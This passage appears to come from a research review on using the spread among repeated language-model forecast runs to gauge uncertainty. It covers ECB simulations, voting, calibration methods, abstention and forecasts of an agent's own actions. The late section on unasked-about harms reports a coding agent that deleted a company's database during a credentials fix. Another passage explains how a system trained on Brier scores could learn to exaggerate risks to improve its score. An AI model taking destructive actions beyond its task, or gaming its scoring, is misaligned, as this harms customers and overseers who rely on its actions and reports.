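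The models in this study scored companies on qualities such as integrity and teamwork rather than making forecasts, and those scores may have little to do with a company's next earnings. The result is a reason not to assume that disagreement between models reflects uncertainty in the world, but it is not strong evidence about models that have all estimated the probability of the same event.

Collodel (2026), in *Interpreting the Interpreter*, studied a setting closer to forecasting. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the transcripts of 293 European Central Bank (ECB) press conferences held between 1998 and 2026, and simulated 30 traders with different attitudes to risk, biases and ways of reading the text. Each simulated trader forecast three interest rates. Collodel found a clear relationship between the standard deviation of those forecasts and the gap between the highest and lowest market rate on the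 following day.

The rank correlation between simulated disagreement and later volatility was 0.38 for the three-month rate, 0.53 for the two-year rate and 0.46 for the ten-year rate. Simpler measures of the text, such as its length or the number of cautious words, had correlations of at most 0.23. The relationship held after controlling for volatility in the three days before the conference. Earlier volatility alone explained 25% of the variation in later volatility, and adding simulated disagreement raised this to 38%.

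Disagreement did better here than in the returns study, and the timing may explain why. A press conference releases new information that earlier prices cannot fully reflect, and the model reads it before the market has finished reacting. Over a whole quarter, most of what moves a share price has not happened yet when the advisors make their forecasts. Disagreement may add the most when the text the model reads contains the source of the uncertainty.

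Leakage is another possible explanation. Most of the conferences took place before the model's training cutoff, and the widest disagreement came during the 2008 financial crisis, the euro debt crisis and the rate rises of 2022 and 2023. If the training data described those periods as turbulent, the model might have generated more disagreement among its traders. Collodel therefore repeated the test on the ten conferences held after the cutoff and found a correlation of 0.43.

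This check is weaker than a test on 30 independent observations, because it pools three interest rates from each of ten conferences. Longer-term rates have wider simulated disagreement and higher volatility, so a correlation could appear even if the model could not distinguish between conferences. With one observation per conference, a rank correlation would need to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level.

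Disagreement over a text does not capture the risk of events unrelated to it, as one of the ten shows. After the March 2026 conference, rates moved far more than the simulated traders' disagreement suggested, mainly because conflict in the Middle East suddenly escalated, which no one could have predicted from the transcript. Lahiri and Sheng's common shocks likewise make disagreement in surveys of economists understate forecast error.

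The disagreement in this study also differs from the spread among repeated runs. The model wrote all 30 traders' forecasts in a single response, so their standard deviation is closer to the model's estimate of how divided the market would be. Collodel treated the variation between runs as noise, and ran the simulation ten times per conference and averaged the results to remove it. On a reliability scale from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise), a single simulation scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and the average of ten scored about 0.75.

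Even where the simulated disagreement ranked conferences informatively, its size needed correcting. Without examples in the prompt, it overstated volatility for all three interest rates. When the prompt included the volatility around the three previous conferences, the average error in a subset of 90 conferences fell from 0.045 to 0.033 percentage points, but the ranking did not significantly improve.

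High volatility after a press conference would make almost any forecast of the next day's rates less accurate, including a forecast of no change. The ECB result is therefore evidence that the spread among a model's forecasts can identify difficult cases, sometimes better than recent volatility can. It does not show that the model's forecasts become less accurate relative to a simple baseline in those cases.

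### Votes on questions with known answers

The strongest positive results come from the setting least like forecasting, questions whose answers people already know. In Jiang (2026), *DISCOUQ*, five copies of the model Qwen3.5-27B, each with a different role such as devil's advocate, answered 2,750 questions on science, medicine, common misconceptions and general reasoning. Jiang tested whether the size of the majority could be used to tell when the majority was wrong. In pairs of one question the majority got right and one it got wrong, the right answer had the larger majority about 77% of the time, counting ties as half.

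The figure was lowest, at 65%, for the only set of yes-or-no questions, the format closest to binary forecasts. Agents that make unrelated mistakes on a yes-or-no question will often still agree, whereas several options give them more ways to differ, so a split vote is more informative.

Reading the arguments helped somewhat. A language model rated each disagreement on points such as the strength of the minority's reasoning and whether it brought in new evidence. A simple statistical model that combined these ratings with the vote raised the average from 77% to 80%. It did better than the vote alone on three of the four sets, but worse on the science questions. Even so, how to treat two forecasts of 0.40 and 0.70 might depend on whether one run found a document that the other missed.

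Mixing in a second model also made the vote better at separating right from wrong answers on the two question sets where Jiang tried it. Separation rose from 65% to 68% on one set and from 80% to 88% on the other, even though the agents disagreed less often. This fits the argument that different models share less of their error, but two question sets are not enough to establish it.

A split vote is a sign of likely error on these questions because each has one correct answer, which a perfect system would always give. Forecasting is different because even a perfect forecaster can't know the outcome of an uncertain event.

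## Acting on the spread when producing a forecast

For a single yes-or-no event, a decision-maker who wants the best result on average needs only the probability. The spread matters if it shows that the probability needs correcting or that more research is worthwhile. Forecasting teams have tried both uses, with mixed results.

### When the spread should change a decision

Suppose a dock strike would cost a company $100,000, and rerouting its cargo in advance would avoid that loss for $40,000. Rerouting is worthwhile if the probability of a strike is above 0.40. If five runs of the model all return 0.30, the expected loss is $30,000, so the company should not reroute. The same is true if the five runs range from 0.10 to 0.50 with a mean of 0.30, because the expected loss is $100,000 times the average probability. A risk-averse company might reroute at a lower probability, but it would use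 the same cutoff for both sets of runs, since the mean alone determines the probability of a strike.

The argument applies only to one-off events. If a supplier's defect rate could be either 10% or 50%, the number of bad parts in a batch of 100 is much harder to predict than if the rate were known to be 30%. Inspecting the first few parts would also help show which rate is right.

The argument also assumes that the mean forecast is the right probability. Suppose events with a mean forecast of 0.30 happen 30% of the time when the runs agree and 40% of the time when they disagree. Changing the second group's forecasts to 0.40 would improve their expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24 and put the company at the point where rerouting breaks even. The improvement in score is the squared distance between the old forecast and the true rate. Forecasts can be improved this way even at a mean of 0.50,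 where no signal can predict the score. If the runs disagree on a group of events with a mean of 0.50 and 60% of those events happen, changing their forecasts to 0.60 also lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.24.

Research has value when it could change the decision. Suppose the company's runs disagree about whether the union has already voted, and a phone call would settle this and move the forecast from 0.30 to either 0.10 or 0.50, with equal probability. At 0.10 the company would not reroute and would expect to lose $10,000. At 0.50 it would reroute for $40,000. The average is $25,000, compared with an expected loss of $30,000 without the call, so the call is worth up to $5,000. If the call could only move the forecast to 0.25 or 0.35, it would be worth nothing, because the company would not reroute either way.

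The spread is only a rough guide to how far research would move a forecast, because runs can differ just from chance variation in wording, or agree because they are all missing the same fact.

### Pulling the forecast towards 50%

If disagreement is a sign of overconfidence, the natural correction is to move the forecast towards 0.50 when the runs disagree. Murphy tested a rule of this kind. It averages the log-odds of the runs, multiplies the average by

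max(f, 1 − c·s),

and converts the result back to a probability. Here s is the standard deviation of the runs' log-odds, c controls how strongly disagreement reduces the multiplier, and f is a floor that limits the reduction.

For example, forecasts of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 have log-odds of 0.41, 0.85 and 2.20, with a mean of 1.15 and a standard deviation of 0.93. With illustrative values of f = 0.5 and c = 0.3, the multiplier is 1 − 0.3 × 0.93 = 0.72. This reduces the mean log-odds to 0.83 and the forecast from 0.76 to 0.70.

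The effect depends heavily on where the forecasts lie between 0 and 1. With the same settings, forecasts of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 combine to 0.054 instead of 0.022, which more than doubles the estimated chance of a rare disaster. Forecasts of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 are much further apart in probability, but they still combine to 0.50 because their mean log-odds are zero. A software fault can also change the result substantially. If four runs return 0.95 and a failed run is counted as 0.50, the rule gives 0.81.

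The rule is a simplified version of a statistical model that usually makes a smaller correction. In the model, each run's log-odds vary randomly around the right value for the question, and the right values vary between questions with standard deviation τ. With K runs, the multiplier is

Kτ²/(Kτ² + s²).

If τ is 1.5 and s is 0.93, the multiplier is 0.89 for three runs and 0.96 for ten. The pull is weak because averaging has already removed most of the sampling noise. A stronger pull makes sense only if wide spreads also accompany errors that the runs share. Where a market price or base rate exists, it is usually a better target for the pull than 0.50.

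Murphy chose f and c by leave-one-out cross-validation on 400 ForecastBench questions. The best setting was no pull at all. The result was the same without market prices in the prompt, so it did not arise simply because runs stayed close to a visible price.

The result suggests that disagreement was not a sign of overconfidence in this system, but spread could still have been related to error. Runs may disagree most on hard questions where the mean is already suitably close to 0.50, and those forecasts would score badly without needing correction. With five runs per question, s is also noisy, which makes a modest benefit hard to detect.

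Yuan and colleagues tried a related method, James–Stein shrinkage, which moves noisy estimates towards a common value to reduce their total squared error. They grouped each question with about six related ones and moved its forecast towards the group's mean. One version uses each question's own spread and gives the group mean a weight of σ²/(σ² + τ²). Here σ² is the variance between runs, and τ² is now the estimated variance of the real differences within the group. If σ is 0.10 and τ is 0.20, the weight is 0.2, and a forecast of 0.80 in a group averaging 0.50 becomes 0.74.

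This version improved the Brier score of single runs by 1.64%. Using one average variance for the whole group improved it by 0.88%, and doing the same in log-odds made it 2.31% worse. The plain mean of ten runs improved it by 6.57%. Since the team needed those ten runs to measure the spread, it was better to average them than to use the spread to adjust a single run.

The choice of shrinkage target probably limited the gains. Each group included the opposite of the original question, and the probabilities of a question and its opposite should average 0.50 whatever the evidence. The groups also included alternative outcomes and stricter or looser versions of the event, whose probabilities can differ greatly for good reasons. The trial applied shrinkage to single runs, so it did not test whether shrinkage would improve a ten-run mean.

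### Pushing the forecast away from 50%

The opposite correction, called extremizing, moves a combined forecast closer to 0 or 1. One justification is that the forecasters may hold different evidence. In the earlier example from human crowds, two forecasts of 0.80 based on independent evidence justified 0.94. If every forecaster starts from even odds and their evidence is independent, their log-odds should be added. If they all have the same evidence, the log-odds should be averaged.

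Multiplying the average log-odds by a factor d covers both cases and everything between them. For forecasts of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, d = 1 gives 0.76, and d = 3, for fully independent evidence, gives 0.97. *AIA Forecaster* sets d to the square root of 3, about 1.73, which Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022. That would give 0.88 for these three forecasts, whereas the illustrative version of Murphy's rule gave 0.70.

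Even averaging log-odds without a multiplier usually gives a more extreme forecast than averaging probabilities, here 0.76 instead of 0.73. Douven notes that the case for averaging log-odds assumes calibrated forecasts that are independent given the outcome. Repeated runs of one model are far from independent, especially when they share search results.

A second justification for correcting a forecast is that the model is too cautious. In an example from *AIA Forecaster*, OpenAI's o3 estimated the chance that the swimmer César Cielo would still hold a world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, but o3 lowered its estimate from 0.98 to 0.97 to allow for surprises. Such caution would need correcting even if every run had the same evidence and gave the same answer, so a narrow spread is not a reason to leave a forecast uncorrected.

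Platt scaling can correct either problem. It multiplies the log-odds of the final forecast by a slope and adds an intercept, both usually fitted to resolved questions. A slope above 1 pushes forecasts away from 0.50, and a slope below 1 pulls them towards it. AIA Forecaster fixes the slope at the square root of 3 and uses no intercept, which turns 0.60 into 0.67, 0.75 into 0.87 and 0.95 into 0.99. This scaling makes forecasts on the wrong side of 0.50 worse. For example, if the event does not happen, changing 0.60 to 0.67 raises the Brier score from 0.36 to 0.45.

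The table compares Brier scores before and after Platt scaling. Dai and colleagues used a version of Platt scaling that rescales the probability instead of its log-odds.

| Forecasts | How the team set the correction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AIA Forecaster*, mean of ten runs | Fixed slope | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |
| *AIA Forecaster*, mean of ten runs | Fitted on a different dataset | 0.1140 | 0.1104 |
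| Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 | Fixed slope | 0.1517 | 0.1542 |
| Dai and colleagues, Qwen3-32B, main test | Fitted on earlier questions | 0.158 | 0.142 |
| Dai and colleagues, Qwen3-32B, Kalshi questions | Fitted on the earlier, non-Kalshi questions | 0.238 | 0.251 |

The same slope helped AIA Forecaster and hurt the GPT-5.1 forecasts. The two systems may differ in how cautious they are. Also, the comparison score of 0.1517 is for single runs, and multiplying a single run's log-odds magnifies its random error along with its information. Averaging runs before scaling reduces that error.

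The models that Dai and colleagues tested were overconfident, so the main gain came from making the forecasts less extreme. This correction failed on Kalshi, a prediction market that was not in the training data, possibly because the share of Yes outcomes was different there. Only 17% of the events in the main test happened, and a correction that lowers forecasts to suit such questions will increase error where Yes outcomes are more common.

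Murphy found no clear overall gain from Platt scaling with Gemini-3.1-Pro, though preliminary results with Kimi K2.5 showed small gains. The forecasts tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and too cautious on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics, and a single Platt scaling slope can't correct both.

### Choosing the direction

The size of the spread does not show whether the forecast should move up or down. Suppose three runs return 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 on whether a candidate will win. If each found a different poll that favours the candidate, the combined evidence is stronger than what any one run used, and the forecast should move up. If all three used the same polls and the run at 0.90 misread one of them, the forecast should move down. The three numbers are the same in both cases, so a forecaster has to read the reasoning to tell them apart.

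Resolved questions can show which case is more common for a particular system. If events with forecasts around 0.80 happen 90% of the time, the forecasts should move away from 0.50. If they happen 70% of the time, the forecasts should move towards it. To find out whether the spread matters, a researcher can make the same comparison separately for wide and narrow spreads, or fit

log-odds of the event = intercept + (a + b·s) × mean log-odds of the runs.

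The coefficient a sets the general correction, and b adjusts it for disagreement among the runs. Suppose a is 1.7 and b is −0.5. If the runs agreed almost perfectly, their log-odds would be multiplied by nearly 1.7. For runs of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, the multiplier would be about 1.24 and the forecast 0.81, which is between the uncorrected 0.76 and the 0.88 that a fixed multiplier of 1.73 would give.

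Murphy's rule could not have detected such a pattern, because its multiplier can never exceed 1. If a system is generally too cautious, cross-validation would set the pull to zero even if the spread were useful for deciding how hard to push. This probably does not fully explain Murphy's result, since Platt scaling, which can push, did not clearly help the same model either. The regression would still be a fairer test of whether the spread can improve a forecast.

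### Learning a distribution from human forecasts

Dai and colleagues trained the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator as an alternative to sampling. It corrects the forecast and estimates its uncertainty in one step by returning a distribution for the event's probability. The mean of this distribution is the new forecast, and the variance measures the uncertainty.

The calibrator learns how wide the distribution should be from the human forecasts in the training data, because it can't learn this from outcomes alone. A beta distribution with parameters 30 and 20 has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.07. One with parameters 3 and 2 has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.20. Both predict Yes with probability 0.60, so they get the same score on any single outcome.

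When Claude Sonnet 4 made the initial forecasts, the calibrator improved the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125, compared with 0.129 for Platt scaling and 0.143 for averaging three runs. Most of the gain came from training on outcomes, since a version without human forecasts scored 0.128. On the Kalshi questions, where Platt scaling made Qwen3-32B's forecasts worse, the calibrator improved their score from 0.238 to 0.228. The calibrator can probably adapt better because its input includes the question, while Platt scaling adjusts every forecast of 0.60 in the same way.

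The calibrator needs only one initial forecast, so it uses much less compute than drawing ten. But its variance predicts how much people would disagree, or how much a market price would move. It does not measure how unstable the model's own answer is, so it would not show that a second run had found a document the first had missed. It is also untested as a way to choose which questions to research.

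### Settling the disagreement with more research

The simplest form of further work is to run the system again. The mean of K runs has a sampling variance of s²/K, where s is now the standard deviation of the probabilities. So for a fixed total number of runs, the sampling variance summed across questions is lowest when each question gets runs in proportion to its spread.

Suppose one question has a spread of 0.05, another has a spread of 0.20, and the budget is 20 runs. Giving each question ten runs leaves an average noise of 0.0021 per question, while giving the first four and the second sixteen leaves 0.0016. The improvement is reliable but tiny compared with typical Brier scores. Estimating each spread also takes a few initial runs, and stopping early when those runs agree may miss a rare but decisive piece of evidence.

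*AIA Forecaster* uses what its ten runs disagree about, rather than how much they disagree. A supervisor searches for evidence on the points of conflict, often by looking up a base rate or checking a claim from one run. The system keeps the mean of the ten forecasts unless it has high confidence in its new forecast. The paper compares this method with simpler ones on the same questions.

| Method | Brier score |
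|---|---|
| One run | 0.1199 |
| Supervisor chooses one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor writes a new forecast without searching | 0.1168 |
| Plain mean of the ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor searches and replaces the mean only when confident | 0.1125 |

Without search, the supervisor did worse than the plain mean. The team read its reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outliers. An outlier may be the only run that identified the decisive evidence, as in the WorldAtlas question, or it may be a mistake, and a supervisor without search cannot check which.

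The comparison does not isolate the benefit of searching, because the best method also falls back on the mean when the supervisor's confidence is low. A supervisor without search might have done better with the same fallback. The comparison also lacks a test of extra searches on points where the runs already agreed, so part of the gain may come from more evidence of any kind.

The supervisor improved on the mean by 0.0015, less than a quarter of the improvement from Platt scaling. On these questions, the plain mean with Platt scaling scored 0.1076, the same as the complete system. The published results therefore don't show that the supervisor adds anything once the forecasts have been rescaled.

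Murphy tried a version of the method on ForecastBench in which the supervisor could search and saw the runs' reasoning but not their probabilities. It did worse than the plain mean. The experiment was preliminary and Murphy gives no figures, so it mainly shows that the gain may not carry over to other systems.

Training a model to compare the runs may work better than prompting one to do so. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model on sets of ten runs, including their reasoning. Its forecasts improved on single runs by 8.88%, compared with 6.57% for the mean of the ten. In their main experiment, where the model read forecasts for related questions instead of repeated runs, removing the reasoning cut the improvement from 9.32% to 2.67%. The reasoning behind conflicting forecasts therefore seems to contain much more useful information than the numbers alone.

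None of these experiments used the spread to decide which questions to send to a supervisor. A system could call the supervisor only when the spread exceeds a threshold, which would save money if most of the benefit comes from those questions. Testing this would require measuring how much the supervisor improves forecasts at each level of spread, not just on average.

### Declining to forecast or asking a person

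A system can also withhold a forecast or pass the question to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who derived rules in 1970 for when a classifier should decline to answer, given the penalties for a wrong answer and for no answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to answer only when an uncertainty score is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and selective risk is the average error on those questions.

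A lower threshold usually reduces selective risk but also reduces coverage, so the best choice depends on what an answer is worth. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a measure for right-or-wrong answers that equals

coverage × (1 − risk − τ),

where τ is the accuracy at which answering is worth no more than staying silent. A system that answers 60% of questions with 10% wrong scores 0.12 if τ is 0.7, while one that answers 90% with 20% wrong scores 0.09. If τ is 0.5, the order reverses, with 0.24 for the selective system and 0.27 for the other.

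A similar calculation using the Brier score works for forecasts, which aren't right or wrong. It starts with the score at which a forecast stops being worth using, subtracts the average score of the forecasts kept, and multiplies the difference by coverage. The next table shows the results for the hypothetical spread quartiles from the discussion of testing, with the widest spreads dropped first.

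| Share of forecasts kept | Average Brier score | Value if forecasts are useful below 0.25 | Value if forecasts are useful below 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.145 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| 75% | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.028 |
| 50% | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| 25% | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.023 |

A user who would otherwise assume 50% should keep every forecast, because even the quarter with the widest spread scores 0.24, which is better than assuming 50%. A user who needs scores below 0.15 should keep only the half with the narrowest spread. Retention curves show how error falls as forecasts are discarded, but not the value of the discarded forecasts.

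If a person will answer the questions that the system declines, the system's error should be compared with that person's error on the same questions. In the hypothetical data, the quarter of forecasts with the widest spread has an average error 0.06 higher than the market's. If human reviewers match the market, handing them that quarter, or 250 of every 1,000 forecasts, lowers the overall average error by 0.015. Handing them the next 250 takes the same amount of work but lowers it by a further 0.005, so it might be worth paying for only the first 250 reviews.

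A cutoff chosen for its results on one set of questions will usually perform worse on later ones, so it should be checked on those too. A single cutoff on the standard deviation will also tend to exclude forecasts near 50%, where the spread can be wider. Setting a separate cutoff for each range of the mean forecast avoids this.

High error alone is a poor reason to ask a person, as the selective forecasts of Halawi and colleagues (2024) show. They looked for conditions under which their system could compete with the human crowd. They kept its forecasts only if the crowd's forecast was between 0.3 and 0.7, the forecast was made on one of the first three of five forecast dates, and the search had found at least five relevant articles. They did not use the spread among the system's runs.

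The crowd was clearly ahead over the whole test set, but on the forecasts that met all three conditions, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd scored 0.247. This lead was small relative to the standard errors of 0.005 and 0.004, and the conditions kept only 22% of forecasts and 43% of questions. A rule that sent the highest-error questions to people would have included many on which the system was as good as the crowd.

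Combining forecasts can be more accurate than choosing between them. In the data of Halawi and colleagues, a simple average of the system's and the crowd's forecasts scored 0.237 on the selected forecasts and 0.146 on all of them, better than either alone in both cases. On the harder set of market questions in *AIA Forecaster*, the system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111, but a blend with about a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106. Both combinations used the same weights for every question. A user could instead give the system less weight when its runs disagree, if resolved questions show that its errors are then larger relative to the market's.

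## Forecasting the consequences of actions

Tests of spread have so far used events that the forecaster could not affect. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) consider this an advantage of *FutureSim*, a benchmark that replays real news to forecasting agents day by day. That advantage disappears when an AI agent working for a company forecasts the results of its own actions.

Suppose an agent at a subscription business has drafted a price notice to all 40,000 customers. Before sending it, the system runs five forecasts of whether more than 2% of customers will cancel within 30 days if the notice goes out. The mean and spread of the five probabilities can be calculated as for any other forecasts, but it is much harder to find out whether the spread predicts error.

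### What "if" means in a forecast

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) distinguishes three probabilities. P(Y) is the chance that Y happens. P(Y | X) is the chance of Y in cases where X happens, for whatever reason. The agent needs the third, P(Y | do(X)), which is the chance of Y if someone makes X happen.

How often an outcome follows an action can differ a lot from how likely the action would make it. Suppose firms tend to send price notices when their costs are rising and customers are already leaving. Cancellations jump in 6% of months with a notice and 2% of months without one, but the notice itself adds only one percentage point to the risk. A model that has learned from such records may forecast a 6% risk of a jump if a firm sends a notice, when the right figure in a month without those problems is 3%. Every sampled forecast could repeat this mistake, so the forecasts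 could agree closely and still be wrong.

The agent also needs the difference between its forecasts with and without the notice, which is noisier than either forecast alone. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.07 and the notice raises the risk by 0.02, the agent needs about 100 runs of each to reduce the noise to half the size of the effect. Asking for both forecasts in the same run should cancel some of the noise, because both then use the same evidence.

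Conditional forecasts allow one check before any outcome is known. The probabilities must satisfy

P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) + P(not X) × P(Y | not X).

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* includes sets of four related questions. In one set, the forecaster estimates the probability that the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, the probability that the Democrats will win the House in 2026, and the probability of reaching the revenue target under each election result. If the forecaster gives the Democrats a 50% chance of winning, and the revenue target a 30% chance if they win and 20% if they lose, then its overall forecast for the target must be 25% to be consistent. But the check uses the probability of the target given an election result, P(Y | X), rather than the effect of that result on the target, so a model that mistakes correlation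 for cause can pass.

### How well language models predict effects

Randomised trials provide the most favourable evidence, because they show what happens both with and without an action. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. Nearly all the studies were randomised trials. Effects were measured in standard deviations of the outcome, so that studies of different outcomes could be compared. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts of 862 effects from 21 papers had an average error of 0.098, compared with 0.122 for using the mean effect in the other papers as the forecast.

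When Vivalt repeated the same requests, Astra's forecasts changed by 0.011 on average, about a ninth of the average error. Nearly all of the error was therefore either common to both runs or due to chance in the trials. Vivalt used the reruns to check repeatability, so they don't show whether the forecasts that changed more were also less accurate.

The models' stated uncertainty was more informative. Vivalt asked for a range with an 80% chance of containing the result, and for five of the six models, the range contained the result 75% to 83% of the time. Errors also tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. Trial size may explain part of this link, since small trials give noisier results and the planned sample size is often available to the model. The same problem arose with Ramdowar's asset returns, where disagreement mostly identified assets that were hard for anyone to predict.

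The consequences of an agent's own plans may also be harder to forecast than the results of these trials. Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans and warns that such studies may be the easiest to predict. Of 14,103 questions drawn from the studies' plans, only 1,459 matched a published result closely enough to enter the main sample.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) tested three language models on data from an experiment with 11 interventions and 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The models predicted participants' climate beliefs, support for climate policies and environmental actions. They were almost as accurate as simple regressions at predicting individual responses, but fell further behind at predicting the effects of the interventions. A model that accurately predicts which customers will cancel may still be poor at predicting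 how a notice will affect cancellations.

A computer game can be replayed from the same point with and without an action, which is impossible in the real world. Lee and colleagues copied saved games of Freeciv, a strategy game about competing civilisations, changed one thing in the copy and played on. In one pilot they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they gave a civilisation 500 gold. In both pilots, telling the models about the change moved their forecasts closer to the outcome on average, for all nine models. Lee and colleagues describe the pilots as demonstrations, not a full benchmark.

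A larger test with the same game had worse results. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, compared the effects that eleven models predicted with the actual differences between edited and unedited copies of a game. Most models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance. But in the main setting, all eleven predicted its size less accurately than a forecast of no effect would have, though Claude Opus 5 nearly matched it. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities in unedited games but ranked eighth at predicting the direction of an effect.

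The models also changed their forecasts about as much after placebo edits, which had almost no effect on the game, as after real ones. The subscription firm could run a similar test by asking for a forecast with the notice sent at 10:05 instead of 10:00. If that changes the forecast as much as cancelling the notice does, the predicted effect of the notice deserves little trust.

These studies test the accuracy of conditional forecasts. No published study seems to have tested whether the spread among a language model's repeated runs predicts the error of a forecast about its own actions.

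### A record of approved actions only

The firm sees customers' reactions only to the notices it sends. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of a court that can't find out whether a defendant would miss a hearing unless the judge grants bail.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem while advising a company that made small loans. If a human officer approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right. But if the officer refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment record to check because the loan was never made.

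The missing cases can matter more than the recorded ones. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 notices, staff approve 800, and 8 of those (1%) cause harm. Anywhere from none to all of the 200 refused notices might have caused harm, so the harm rate for all 1,000 proposals is between 0.8% and 20.8%. D'Amour explains how to calculate such limits. The range between them widens as people refuse more of the AI's proposed actions.

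Using the spread to decide which actions to allow makes it harder to test whether the spread predicts harm. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposals with a wide spread would cause harm, compared with 2 of every 100 with a narrow spread. If staff block every proposal with a wide spread, they record outcomes only for those with a narrow spread and can't compare the two groups. If staff instead investigate 100 proposals with a wide spread and approve the 50 that look safe, perhaps one of those causes harm. Both groups then have a recorded harm rate of 2%, so the spread looks useless even though staff used it to find the riskier proposals.

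Random assignment avoids part of the problem. To measure the effect of the notice, the firm could send it to 400 customers chosen at random, 1% of the total, and compare them with the rest. It could also approve a random sample of low-stakes proposals, regardless of the spread in their forecasts, and use the outcomes to test whether spread predicts forecast error. Neither method suits an action that can't be tried on a small scale or undone.

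### Forecasts that change the outcome

If the agent forecasts that the notice will cause mass cancellations and the firm drops the notice, the cancellations never happen. Scoring the forecast against that outcome counts a useful warning as a bad error, and if all five runs agreed on 0.90, the error will also look confident.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) analyses this with a simplified epidemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above 0.5, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A forecast of 0.9 leads to few cases and a forecast of 0.1 leads to many, so no single probability can be right. A pair of conditional forecasts can be right if it gives many cases a probability of 1 without distancing and 0 with it. This works because the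 forecast affects the outcome only through the decision on distancing. If customers read the forecast themselves and cancelled because of it, forecasts conditional on the notice would have the same problem.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because only the forecast for the action the firm takes can be checked. Suppose the true risk of harm is 0.30 with the notice and 0.01 without it, and the firm sends notices when the forecast risk is below 0.40. If the system correctly forecasts 0.30, the firm sends the notice and the expected Brier score is 0.21. If the system exaggerates the risk to 0.50, the firm doesn't send the notice, and the system is scored on its accurate forecast of 0.01 for that case. Its expected score is then about 0.01, which is lower, and so better. Training on the Brier score could therefore teach a system to exaggerate the risk of actions whose results are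 hard to predict, and its runs might all exaggerate by the same amount. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can fail in this way. One of their remedies adds the decision-maker's payoff to the score, so that good decisions also improve the system's score.

Accurate forecasts can also do harm. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that forecasts of social events can always be accurate by a certain statistical standard, however much they influence those events, but finds that such forecasts are often undesirable. For example, a firm that expects to lose customers might cut its support staff and lose them because of the cuts, so that its accurate forecast helped cause the loss.

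### Harms that nobody asked about

In July 2026, CX Foundation (2026) reported that the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap had emailed a customer a price notice containing a typo. The price of the customer's subscription was due to rise from $66 to $69.50 for 48 rolls, but the email listed $69.50 as the price for 24 rolls. When the customer asked about it, the company's AI support agent confirmed the wrong price, and the company suspended the agent. Forecasts of how many customers would cancel over a $3.50 increase could have been accurate and in close agreement, but they would not have covered the typo or the agent's wrong answer.

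Euronews (2026) described a more serious case in April. A coding agent trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software that rental businesses use to manage bookings. The businesses temporarily lost access to their customer records, and PocketOS recovered the data two days later. If someone had asked the agent for the probability that its change would fix the mismatch, the spread of its answers would not have measured the risk that the change would delete the database.

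A system can list possible harms before forecasting them, but the list may be incomplete. The agents in *FutureSim* had to name the possible answers to each question themselves. The best agent, GPT-5.5, gave its highest probability to the right answer on only 25% of 330 questions about world news. In 27% of the cases where its final answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 0.5.

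Comparing the lists of possible harms from several runs may be more useful than comparing their numbers. If one run in five mentions a possible misprint in the price, the other four have omitted that harm, not given it a probability of zero, and the system should prompt them about it before it calculates any spread.

### Rare harms and the choice of average

Routine actions rarely cause harm, so a test of the signal has very few harmful cases to use. If 200 actions each have a 1% chance of causing harm, the expected number of harmful ones is two, and there is a 13% chance of none at all. If two are harmful, both will be in the half with the wider spreads about a quarter of the time by chance alone. If harm were three times as common in the wide half, at 1.5% against 0.5%, a test would need about 3,100 actions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.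 Even 200 narrow-spread actions without any harm are weak evidence of safety, because that result is compatible with a harm rate of up to 1.5%.

Simulations can produce many more bad outcomes to learn from. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of a model's forecasts of civilisations' treasuries in the game Freeciv. At the longest horizons, about 50% of outcomes fell below the model's 10th percentile, when only 10% should have. The model had badly underestimated the risk of large losses.

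When a harm is rare, the agent's choice can also depend on how the runs are combined. Suppose sending the notice is worth $10,000, a harmful mistake in it would cost $500,000, and the five runs give probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.06 for such a mistake. Sending is worthwhile if the probability is below 0.02. The table shows the results of several methods from earlier sections, including the rule that pulls forecasts towards 50% when runs disagree, with the same illustrative settings.

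| Method | Combined probability | Expected gain from sending |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.010 | $5,000 |
| Mean | 0.020 | $0 |
| Average log-odds | 0.014 | $2,800 |
| Average log-odds × 1.73 | 0.0007 | $9,700 |
| Average log-odds, pulled towards 50% | 0.040 | −$9,900 |

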